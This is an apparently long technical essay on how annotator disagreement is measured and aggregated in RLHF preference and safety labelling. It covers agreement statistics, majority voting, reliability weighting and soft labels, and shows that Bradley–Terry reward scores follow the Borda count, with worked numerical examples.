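Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept her own overall rate of giving each answer but assigned the answers at random. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 posts as harmful, and they agree on 90 posts. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of posts, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. If each had marked 50 posts as harmful and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

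This makes a large difference in practice. *Beyond Majority Voting* lists both measures for dozens of datasets. In an English hate-speech dataset where about 9% of posts are hateful, annotators were unanimous on 75% of posts, but kappa was 0.28. In an Amharic dataset with labels spread more evenly across hate, abuse and neutral, annotators were unanimous on only 53% of posts, but kappa was 0.60.

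Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can count a near miss on a rating scale as less serious than a large gap. The chance level is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. In the example where each annotator labelled 10 posts harmful, 20 of the 200 labels are harmful, so two random labels differ 18.1% of the time. The annotators disagreed on 10% of posts, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45. Weighted kappa also allows for near misses, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues use it to report agreement of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

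Xu and Jurgens point out that both statistics fail to distinguish ambiguous items from unreliable annotators. A kappa of 0.27 could come from careless people who would all agree if they paid attention, or from careful people with firmly opposed tastes. Better training or stricter screening would only help in the first case.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same person a question twice can separate accidental slips from settled differences between people. Suppose each annotator has a settled yes or no answer to every item but sometimes gives the other one by accident, and so contradicts herself on 25% of repeated items. Two annotators with the same settled answers and the same slip rate would also contradict each other on 25% of items. Only disagreement above that level points to a settled difference.

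Suppose two annotators choose between two labels, and each contradicts their own earlier answer on 25% of items when asked again. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues that found about this rate across four language tasks. If the two annotators disagree on 40% of items, their settled answers differ on about 30%. Where their settled answers differ, their labels disagree three quarters of the time, because a slip by exactly one of them makes the labels match. Where their settled answers agree, such a slip makes the labels disagree a quarter of the time. The total disagreement is therefore 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.40.

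Repeating questions to check annotators' consistency does not show whether they understand the questions in the same way. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Each will give the same answers the second time, so their disagreement will look like a settled difference in preferences when it comes from an ambiguous question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend interviewing annotators to find such cases. They also suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat so that people don't answer from memory. They calculate that 10,000 labels at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and that repeating 5% of the items adds $250.

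Few preference datasets deliberately have the same person rate the same exchange more than once, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations from 1,500 people. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same exchange with the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same survey questions months apart were often only weakly related. Another 14 cases looked like preferences constructed on the spot. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced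 one day and evasive the next, and one person gave it scores of 87 and 54.

These cases show that such answers exist in real training data, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected only large discrepancies. Their estimates of how often such discrepancies occur in PRISM also vary widely, from 20% of 683 near-identical pairs in the main analysis to 55% of about 44,000 pairs in an appendix check that used the same similarity threshold. Some of the discrepancies may also have a reasonable explanation, since PRISM participants scored opening replies side by side, and a plain greeting can look better or worse depending on the replies next to it.

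Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much wording affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. On three pairs of requests that one researcher had judged equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. But across all annotators, the first version averaged about 80 and the second about 65. When a whole group's ratings shift in the same direction, many of its members have probably noticed a difference between the requests, such as the open disregard for alarms in the first version. The annotators may not have agreed with the researcher that the pairs were equivalent.

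### Removing inconsistent annotators

In this paper, removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The measure of inconsistency doesn't involve repeated questions, so this figure may not show how much noise gets into safety labels. Readers could easily take it that way, and it is the paper's figure most likely to be cited.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variation in her ratings within a theme by the variation they would expect in a random selection of her ratings. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about drugs at 95 each. Another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95, because the prompts range from a question about side effects to a plan for dealing. Only the first annotator counts as perfectly consistent by this measure, even if both would repeat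 every rating exactly.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent judgements make labels more permissive. But the measure may be classing people as inconsistent because they draw finer distinctions, in which case removing them removes a more permissive point of view.

The flipped labels come from a simulation that drew five annotators for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Ghafouri and colleagues report in the appendix that 17 prompts flip when they draw only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 when they draw only from the other half. They don't show how they get from these counts to 18.6%, or how many labels flip when they keep a random half. A 13-point shift would plausibly change many labels, because it will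 carry many borderline prompts over the threshold. The result is therefore good evidence that labels depend on whose judgements a developer keeps, but weak evidence that the discarded judgements were noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

### Majority vote

The best argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that each item has a correct answer and that annotators make their mistakes independently. If each of three annotators is right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

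p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three annotators are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (34.3% when all three are right plus 44.1% when exactly two are). With five such annotators the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven, 92.2%. But if each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of eleven only 24.7%, so adding people makes the labels worse. At exactly 50%, adding people changes nothing. Accuracy this low can occur on real tasks. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2021 study in which untrained annotators did no better than chance at telling human text from the output of GPT-3, an early language model.

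Shared mistakes weaken the theorem considerably. Suppose that 80% of items are straightforward and each annotator gets them right 85% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because everybody misreads the same instruction, and each annotator gets only 10% of those right. Average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of three annotators is now right only 75.7% of the time, instead of 78.4%. With hundreds of annotators, accuracy levels off near 80%, because the majority gets nearly every straightforward item right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

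The theorem doesn't apply where there is no correct answer. A person who finds a joke offensive when most people don't isn't giving a wrong answer. If annotators are consulted to show what a community thinks, or because they have authority over the system's behaviour, majority voting needs some other justification.

Keeping only one winning reply per prompt also discards replies that the majority would have accepted. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI-written replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies, and three people marked each reply as acceptable or not, accepting as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more people. One reply that a majority accepted explained the tension between Malay as a national language and the habits of private companies, but it lost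 to a more practical reply that all three people accepted.

Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw. If each acceptance had been an independent event with that probability, a reply would have won a majority 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such replies. The observed 79% is therefore no evidence that distinct groups favoured different replies, and mostly reflects how easy the participants were to satisfy. It still matters for comparison data, because an annotator who must choose one reply records the other as worse, even if she would have been happy with both. On 44 of the 107 prompts, the top replies were tied, so the winner depended on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

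Before RLHF was widespread, researchers had already asked who loses from majority voting. Chua and colleagues credit Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), with showing that majority labels can under-represent some sociodemographic groups and bias the models trained on them. Which groups lose seems to depend on the task. Xu and Jurgens cite several studies in which judgements of toxicity, including judgements of African American English, varied with annotators' racial and political attitudes. Demographic differences explained little on tasks with less social content, such as rating how similar two words are. Developers can only tell which case applies if they keep each person's labels, and many datasets contain only the merged result.

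### Weighting annotators by reliability

Majority voting gives an expert and a careless worker one vote each. In 1979, Dawid and Skene introduced a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is without any correct answers to check against. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody has seen.

1. Start from the votes. If two of three annotators say "harmful", give "harmful" a provisional probability of two thirds.
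2. Compare each annotator's answers with the provisional labels, and estimate how often she gives each answer when the label is harmful and when it is not. Estimate how common harmful items are as well.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The recalculation uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a label is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by the probability of each annotator's answer if that label were true. Suppose an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 says a post is harmful, two annotators with accuracies of 0.6 say it is not, and both labels are equally common. The probability of getting these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the post is harmful and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is not. The probability that the post is harmful is then 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036),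 or 80%, although the majority said otherwise. It would take six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 to outweigh the one at 0.9. If only a tenth of posts were harmful, the same three answers would give a probability of 31%.

This is often a clear improvement for factual questions, particularly when the people who know the answer are outnumbered. The problem is that the second step measures accuracy by agreement with labels derived from the other annotators.

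Suppose ten people label 100 posts and all agree on 70 of them. The other 30 posts contain a slur that some of its targets now use among themselves. Seven annotators call these posts harmful, and three, who belong to the targeted group, call them acceptable. No one chose a label by mistake. But the provisional labels follow the seven, so their estimated accuracy is close to 100% (say 99%, to keep the arithmetic finite), and that of the three is 70%. If both labels are equally common, these accuracies imply a probability of less than one in a trillion that a disputed post is acceptable, even though three of the ten annotators said it was.

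Reliability weighting can overrule such a group even when its members happen to outnumber the others on a small panel, where majority voting would adopt their label. Suppose a new post of the same kind goes to two of the three and one of the seven. A majority vote would label it acceptable. With the estimated accuracies, the odds of "acceptable" are (0.7/0.3)² to 99, or a probability of about 5%.

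Asking annotators the same question twice would help here. An annotator who errs at random on 30% of items will repeat her own answer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while the three in the example would repeat theirs almost every time. A developer who checks this before weighting can treat low agreement with others as a sign of unreliability only in people who also disagree with themselves. Xu and Jurgens's 2025 model, NUTMEG, adapts the method to estimate a separate true label for each demographic group. It would preserve the three annotators' view if the developers had recorded which group the three belonged to, and if that group didn't itself contain a minority.

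### Soft labels

A soft label for each disputed post would be 70% harmful and 30% acceptable. Training on it normally means minimising the cross-entropy

−[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)]

where s is the share of annotators who said "harmful" and q is the model's predicted probability of that answer. The expression is smallest when q equals s, so the best possible prediction is 70%. With a majority label, s becomes 1, and training rewards the model for pushing its prediction ever closer to certainty. This is one way that majority labels can produce overconfident models.

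A small panel can misrepresent the population it is drawn from. If 30% of a population would call a post acceptable and the rest would call it harmful, three people drawn at random will all call it harmful 34% of the time, and the soft label will show no disagreement. Soft labels also mix annotators' mistakes with their opinions. If everyone thinks a post is harmful but mislabels it by mistake 30% of the time, the expected label is 70/30, the same as when 30% of people find the post acceptable.

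An even split on a comparison is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody cares which reply wins, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the second case. They trained standard Bradley–Terry models on majority labels and on every individual vote, and compared them with models that predict a spread of scores for each reply. The table shows the share of individual votes each model predicted correctly, then how well it identified pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

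| Reward model | Votes predicted, MultiPref | Votes predicted, HelpSteer2 | Division detected, MultiPref | Division detected, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.683 | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.678 | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average score and spread | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for scores 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.659 | not tested | 0.648 |

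Keeping every vote made the Bradley–Terry models less decisive overall, but no better at identifying divisive pairs. A model that gives each reply a single score cannot represent disagreement about that reply. The models that predict a spread can, and they detected divisive pairs better with little loss of accuracy, or none for the average-and-spread model. They are still far from reliable. A score of 0.615 means that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one only about 62% of the time.

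A cheaper idea is to ask an existing language model to estimate how people would split. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with four open models on three English datasets of hateful, offensive and abusive language. They told the models to consider different perspectives and asked for a single label, a list of individual annotators' labels or a set of probabilities. The approach was workable without examples in the prompt, but when labelled examples were added, the models often failed to reproduce the full range of human judgements, even though some examples came from items chosen for high disagreement. The instruction to consider different perspectives helped the models predict the majority label, but they still had difficulty with individual judgements. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Xu and Jurgens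 also cite 2026 work on models that reason at length before answering, which found that the extra reasoning mainly helped the models settle on a final answer and did little to get the proportions right.

### Predicting each annotator

Soft labels record how many people dissented but not which people. To keep that information, developers can train a model to predict each annotator's answer separately. In one design, a shared network processes the text and feeds a separate output layer for each person. In another, the model learns a short list of numbers describing each person's habits and combines it with the text, which makes this practical for thousands of people. Per-person reward models apply the same idea to comparisons between outputs.

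In the reclaimed-slur example, such a model could learn that three particular annotators accept these posts and predict their answers to new ones. The developers could then decide how much weight to give the three, and change that decision later without collecting new labels. Adding demographic information is less certain to help. Xu and Jurgens describe the evidence as mixed, and cite 2025 work suggesting that models given both an annotator's own record and her demographic group rely more on the record.

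The practical obstacle is that most annotators label too little. *Beyond Majority Voting* gives the example of a Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset with 11 annotators, one of whom labelled 7,982 posts and another only 676. Training a separate model for each person can therefore backfire. On an Igbo hate-speech dataset, combining such models scored 69.8 out of 100, compared with 83.7 for a model trained on majority labels. On Somali emotion labels the scores were 24.1 and 47.7. (The measure is macro F1, which averages performance over the possible labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones.)

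As a compromise, the researchers predicted the labels of clusters of annotators. They calculated kappa for each pair of people on the items both had labelled, grouped those who tended to agree, and took a majority vote within each group. Clustering gives each model more data and requires no personal information. Where the same three to five people had labelled every item, each person formed a separate cluster. Across 13 hate-speech datasets, a network with one output for each cluster averaged 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels. Across 12 sentiment datasets, the best cluster method averaged 55.1, compared with 42.7 for training on majority labels.

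The sentiment result is unreliable. The majority-trained model's training probably collapsed on four of the 12 datasets, where it scored almost exactly what it would have scored by giving every post the most common label. In Nigerian Pidgin, for example, 55% of posts are negative, so a model that always answers "negative" would get about 23.7, and the majority-trained model got 23.5. On the other eight datasets, majority-label training averaged 52.6 and beat all the cluster methods, the best of which averaged 48.3. But the cluster methods seem to have collapsed in the same way on some of those eight, so the comparison is mainly evidence of unstable training. The hate-speech result is more reliable, because only the English and Zulu datasets clearly have the same problem. Leaving them out halves the gap, but the cluster method still leads by 72.5 to 66.1.

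Even the more robust result does not measure faithfulness to the minority. The researchers combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and scored them against the original majority labels, so the gain shows that modelling people separately can help a system predict what most of them will say. A model could score perfectly on this test and still be wrong about every dissenter. To check whether a model has kept a minority's view, a tester would need to hold out some of the minority's own labels and compare the model's predictions with them.

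## How pooled comparisons become one reward score

In most RLHF pipelines, developers pool all the annotators' comparisons and fit one score to each output, without modelling annotators separately. The fitting procedure ranks the outputs as a particular voting rule would, and that rule has well-known strengths and faults.

### What the fit minimises

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the basis of the canonical reward model and as a useful approximation that often works well. In shorter notation, it puts the chance that a person prefers output a to output b at σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic curve. Training looks for the scores that minimise the total loss over all recorded comparisons, and each comparison contributes

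log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the winner's score is two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it is two points lower.

When annotators disagree about a pair, their choices pull the scores in opposite directions. Suppose 80% of people prefer a to b. As with a soft label, the best prediction is the actual share, which puts a's score log 4, or about 1.39, above b's. The scores can match any split between two outputs, but with three or more outputs there may be no set of scores that matches every pair's split, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

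### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The compromise is simple to describe under ideal conditions, where one prompt has a fixed list of n outputs and the developers have unlimited comparisons, cover every pair equally often and can give each output any score. If P(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, the Borda count of a is the average of P(a, b) over all the other outputs b.

Raising r(a) slightly changes the loss on the pair (a, b) at the rate

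σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a, b)

This is the predicted share who prefer a, minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences must add up to zero over all of a's rivals:

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a, b)

The scores can therefore be wrong about every individual pair, but they must give the right average win rate for each output, which is its Borda count.

It remains to show that a higher Borda count means a higher score. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over every output c on the list. For output a, f(r(a)) includes a comparison of a with itself, which adds σ(0) = ½, so

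f(r(a)) = (n − 1) × Borda(a) + ½

The function f is the same for every output and increases with t, so one output scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. If an output wins all its comparisons, the loss keeps falling as its score grows, so no finite score minimizes it. Adding a small penalty on large scores solves this without changing the ranking.

The result is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo proposed what is now called the Bradley–Terry model in the late 1920s to rank players in tournaments, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for average win rates from Zermelo through Bradley and Terry, Ford (1957), Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983), who all assumed that the data followed the model. They credit a 2009 paper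 by Anderson and colleagues with the statement closest to the general result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated that result for RLHF, where the model is usually false because annotators differ.

Many different tables of win rates have the same averages. *To stay discovered* (2018) shows that the Bradley–Terry table is the one with maximum entropy, which means that it adds as little as possible to what the averages imply. The scores therefore lose any further pattern in the comparisons, such as a Condorcet cycle.

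Direct preference optimisation doesn't avoid the problem because it supplies no theory of whose preferences count, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. A bigger problem is that real reward models don't meet the ideal conditions. They cannot score each output independently of the others, and this restriction can make them rank one output above another that everyone prefers.

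### Information that a minority badly needs

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effect with an imaginary chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company that makes it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the trained chatbot leaves the grant out.

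Suppose that for 80% of students, omitting the information is worth 1 and giving it is worth 0. For the other 20%, omitting it is worth 0 and giving it is worth 10.

| | Value to 80% | Value to 20% | Average utility | Share who prefer it | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the information | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.69 |
| Give the information | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% | −0.69 |

Giving the information has the higher average utility, but omitting it gets the higher fitted score. The gap of 1.39 between the scores reflects how many students prefer omission, not how much they would gain from it. If the information were worth 1,000 to each low-income student, the comparisons and the scores would not change. Giving it has the higher average utility whenever it is worth more than 4 to each of them.

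Reweighting the pool wouldn't help as long as low-income students remained a minority. Stating the student's family income in each prompt would help, because the reward model could then learn different scores for the two groups.

Average utility isn't obviously the right standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count also averages over people, but it averages ranks instead of utilities. For each person, it takes the share of listed outputs that she likes less than the one being scored, with ties counting half. An output already at the top of her list gains nothing from being worth ten times as much to her. This is bad for the low-income students, but it also stops people from gaining influence by having extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that catered to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting ranks is defensible if annotators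 have authority over the system and each is supposed to have an equal say. But if the developers mean to benefit the system's users, they need to know how much each outcome matters to those users.

### When the scores track average utility

The fitted scores and average utility rank outputs in the same order if people's disagreements affect every output alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues divide a person's utility for an output into the average across people and her own deviation from it. Suppose the deviations are independent from one output to the next and have the same distribution for all of them. An output with a higher average then has a better chance against any given rival, so it also has a higher Borda count. (The proof also requires that even a small difference in averages affects how often an output wins, which is true of normally distributed deviations, for example.)

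This condition is plausible if annotators share the same values and misjudge every output by similar random amounts. It is much less plausible if they hold different values, because they usually disagree more about some outputs than others. In the grant example, the standard deviation of students' utilities is 4 for giving the information and 0.4 for omitting it.

The scores can be wrong even if a majority prefers the output with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three outputs, here called X, Y and Z.

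| Output | Value | Average utility | Win rates | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 0.60 |
| Y | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 40% against X, 90% against Z | 0.65 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% against X, 10% against Y | 0.25 |

The 10% who value Y at 1 are among the 40% who value X at 0. X has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the other two outputs, yet Y gets the highest score. This happens only because so many annotators prefer Y to Z. If they had compared only X and Y, X would have scored higher. The order of two outputs can therefore depend on which other outputs were compared, and near-duplicate outputs make this weakness worse.

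No other way of fitting scores to the same data can always recover average utility. Suppose output X is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, Y is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, Y is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Y should therefore rank above X in the first population and below it in the second. But exactly half the people choose Y in both, so a developer could not tell the populations apart from any number of comparisons.

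Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled win rates don't determine average utility, even if people who barely care about a choice answer inconsistently and those with a lot at stake give the same answer every time. The logistic curve distorts the size of differences in utility. Suppose each student in the grant example follows the Bradley–Terry model with her own utilities. The richer students then choose omission 73% of the time and the low-income students almost never do, so omission wins about 58% of comparisons overall. Making the grant information more valuable to the low-income students barely changes this figure, because they already choose it nearly every time.

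Developers could collect ratings instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary least-squares fit to people's utilities would converge on the average, even if the model had no information about who supplied them. In practice, developers collect ratings rather than utilities, and one person's 10 may mean the same as another's 6. People with a stake in the result can also exaggerate, and the same person's ratings can be unstable, as in PRISM. Developers can recover more from comparisons if they record which ones came from the same person.

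### A compromise that was nobody's first choice

The fit can also favour an output that nobody likes best. Suppose a pool of annotators consists of three equal camps, which rank four outputs as follows:

- A > D > B > C
- B > D > C > A
- C > D > A > B

The table gives the share of annotators who prefer the output in each row to the one in each column.

| | A | B | C | D | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
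| A | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| B | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| D | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | – | 2/3 |

No camp ranks D first, but D has the highest Borda count. Its fitted score is 0.69 above those of A, B and C, which are equal. Two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is a Condorcet cycle. The equal scores imply an even split on each of these pairs.

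There is a good case for D, because two thirds of the annotators would vote to keep it over any proposed rival. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability over narrower but stronger support, and so ranks polarising outputs lower. They also report the standard criticism that it can favour bland outputs over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. A hedged reply to a moral question might be everyone's second choice because it treats each person's view fairly, or because it says nothing of substance.

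The rankings alone don't show which description is right. Suppose each camp values its favourite at 10, its third choice at 1 and its last at 0. A, B and C then each average 3.67 across the camps. If every camp values D at 9, D is an excellent compromise. If every camp values D at 2, making D the target would go against a unanimous preference, because every camp would do better with a mixture that produced A, B and C a third of the time each, which has an expected value of 3.67 to each camp. Yet the camps' rankings, and so the fitted scores, are identical in both cases.

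The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues list as a risk of RLHF. Suppose three of five annotators rank three outputs F > G > H and the other two rank G > F > H. F has a Borda count of 0.8 and G has 0.7. If the two annotators who prefer G falsely rank F last, F drops to 0.6 and G wins. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, and they seldom know how others will answer. The risk is greater when the comparisons come from users or campaigners who care about the result.

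### Hidden context

Family income in the grant example is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context usually includes the annotator's identity, her passing moods and mistakes, facts only she knows, and the standard by which she judged. The Borda result covers all of these, because P(a, b) averages over every hidden circumstance as well as every person.

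Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH dataset to test the effect of mixing two standards. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply in one part of the dataset and the less harmful reply in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each part alone and on both together. They then gave the models prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, each with one safe reply and one harmful reply, and counted how often the harmful reply scored higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human annotators about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful, where guessing would get 50%.

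| Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model rated helpfulness almost as well as the helpfulness model, but it favoured harmful replies far more often than the harmlessness model did. A harmful reply that follows instructions is usually more helpful than a refusal, so helpfulness can outweigh harm when both are combined in a single score. Someone who had labelled the data for harmlessness would have rejected this trade-off on a quarter of the prompts.

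The experiment created some of the problem it measured. In the original data, the harmlessness comparisons mostly came from prompts that invited harm, so a pooled model could tell from the prompt which standard to apply. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original annotator, the two agreed only 63% of the time. The 25.1% figure therefore shows what can happen when the standard is hidden, not how often Anthropic's original labels would have led to the same mistake. The researchers also didn't train chatbots against their reward models, which were built on a small 2023 language model.

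### Scores with a spread

As a way to detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of possible scores. In one version, every output has an average score μ and a variance s², and the predicted chance that people prefer a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of people prefer a. With variances of 8, it predicts only 60%. The other version estimates a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. Both are still trained on ordinary comparisons and need no record of who made them.

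In a simulation, the researchers numbered the possible outputs from 0 to 1. An output below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone, while one above 0.8 was worth either double its number or nothing, with equal probability. Average utility therefore kept rising up to 1, but ordinary scores followed the Borda count and were highest for the safe outputs just below 0.8. The distributional models gave wide spreads to the outputs above 0.8, correctly marking where the hidden factor mattered.

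To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted a measure from regression:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within outputs)

If the average scores of different outputs have a variance of 3, and the possible scores of a typical output have a variance of 1, then r² is 0.75 and the remaining quarter of the variation comes from hidden context. On the Anthropic data, the version with averages and variances gave an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for both together. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, giving it their lowest r², but the values depend heavily on the version. An r² of 0.53 came from data with a single standard in the ten-score version and from data with two conflicting standards in the other. The measure can therefore be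 used to compare datasets, but not to establish that one of them is free of hidden context.

The spread can also make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked outputs by the bottom 1% of their estimated scores instead of the average, so a disputed output needed a much higher average to win. With the ten-score version, the share of prompts on which the harmful reply ranked higher fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, and agreement on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. With the other version, the share fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and agreement on helpfulness dropped by two points. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, because both versions did worse than the ordinary pooled model when ranked by their averages.

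Caution of this kind would make the grant example worse. Even if a model estimated the students' utilities correctly, the method would avoid giving the grant information because students disagree so much about its value. Giving it has an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, so under a normal distribution the bottom 1% begins at about −7.3, compared with about −0.1 for omitting it. The method protects people from outputs that some of them find harmful, but it also withholds outputs that some of them badly need. A developer would have to look at the disputed cases to tell these two kinds of output apart, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend examining such cases by hand.

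### One label per comparison

The Borda result assumes that developers know how the whole population would divide on each pair, but most pay for only one judgement per pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why RLHF works as well as it does. By the usual standards of voting theory, the Borda count is flawed because it can pass over a Condorcet winner, an output that wins a majority against each of the others, as it did with X in the earlier example.

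With exactly one label per pair, every recorded win rate is either 0 or 1, and the Borda count measures how many comparisons an output won. An output that won all its comparisons must therefore come first. Xiao and colleagues prove that in this setting the fit always ranks the Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one, and reproduces the full ranking if the labels are consistent with one.

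However, the theorem is about the labels, and a single label can misrepresent the people it came from. Suppose a developer draws a different person at random to judge each pair of X, Y and Z. X wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and so does Y. Z wins both of its comparisons 4% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. The fit reliably finds the winner among the labels when there is one, but that winner is as likely to be Y as X, even though a majority of the population prefers X to each rival.

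Other labelling arrangements weaken the argument. OpenAI's early annotators each ranked four to nine replies to a prompt, which produced six to 36 comparisons from one person. The "majority winner" for that prompt is then just that person's favourite. Reward models also generalise across prompts. If thousands of similar prompts have one label each, those labels together will reflect how the population divides, so the fit probably moves back towards the Borda count.

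Xiao and colleagues interpret the theorem cautiously, calling RLHF's success on these tests "largely incidental" because it results from developers not paying for a second label on each pair. They also show that having one label per pair doesn't guarantee that RLHF satisfies unanimity. If the labels favour a over b, b over c and c over a, all three outputs get the same score, even though every recorded comparison of a and b favoured a.

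### Taking majority votes before fitting

When developers have several labels for each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend reducing them to one majority label before fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of rivals each one beats by majority. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already merge labels this way, usually to remove noise.

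| Example | Highest score with all votes pooled | Highest score with majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grant information | Omit it | Omit it |
| X, Y and Z | Y | X |
| Three camps | D | D |

If every annotator gives a complete ranking, the Copeland rule always respects unanimity and selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the X, Y and Z example, it also selects the output with the highest average utility. However, it doesn't help the low-income students, and it removes the evidence that they exist. A fit to all the votes gives a score gap of 1.39, which reflects the 80/20 split, whereas a majority label records only that omission won.

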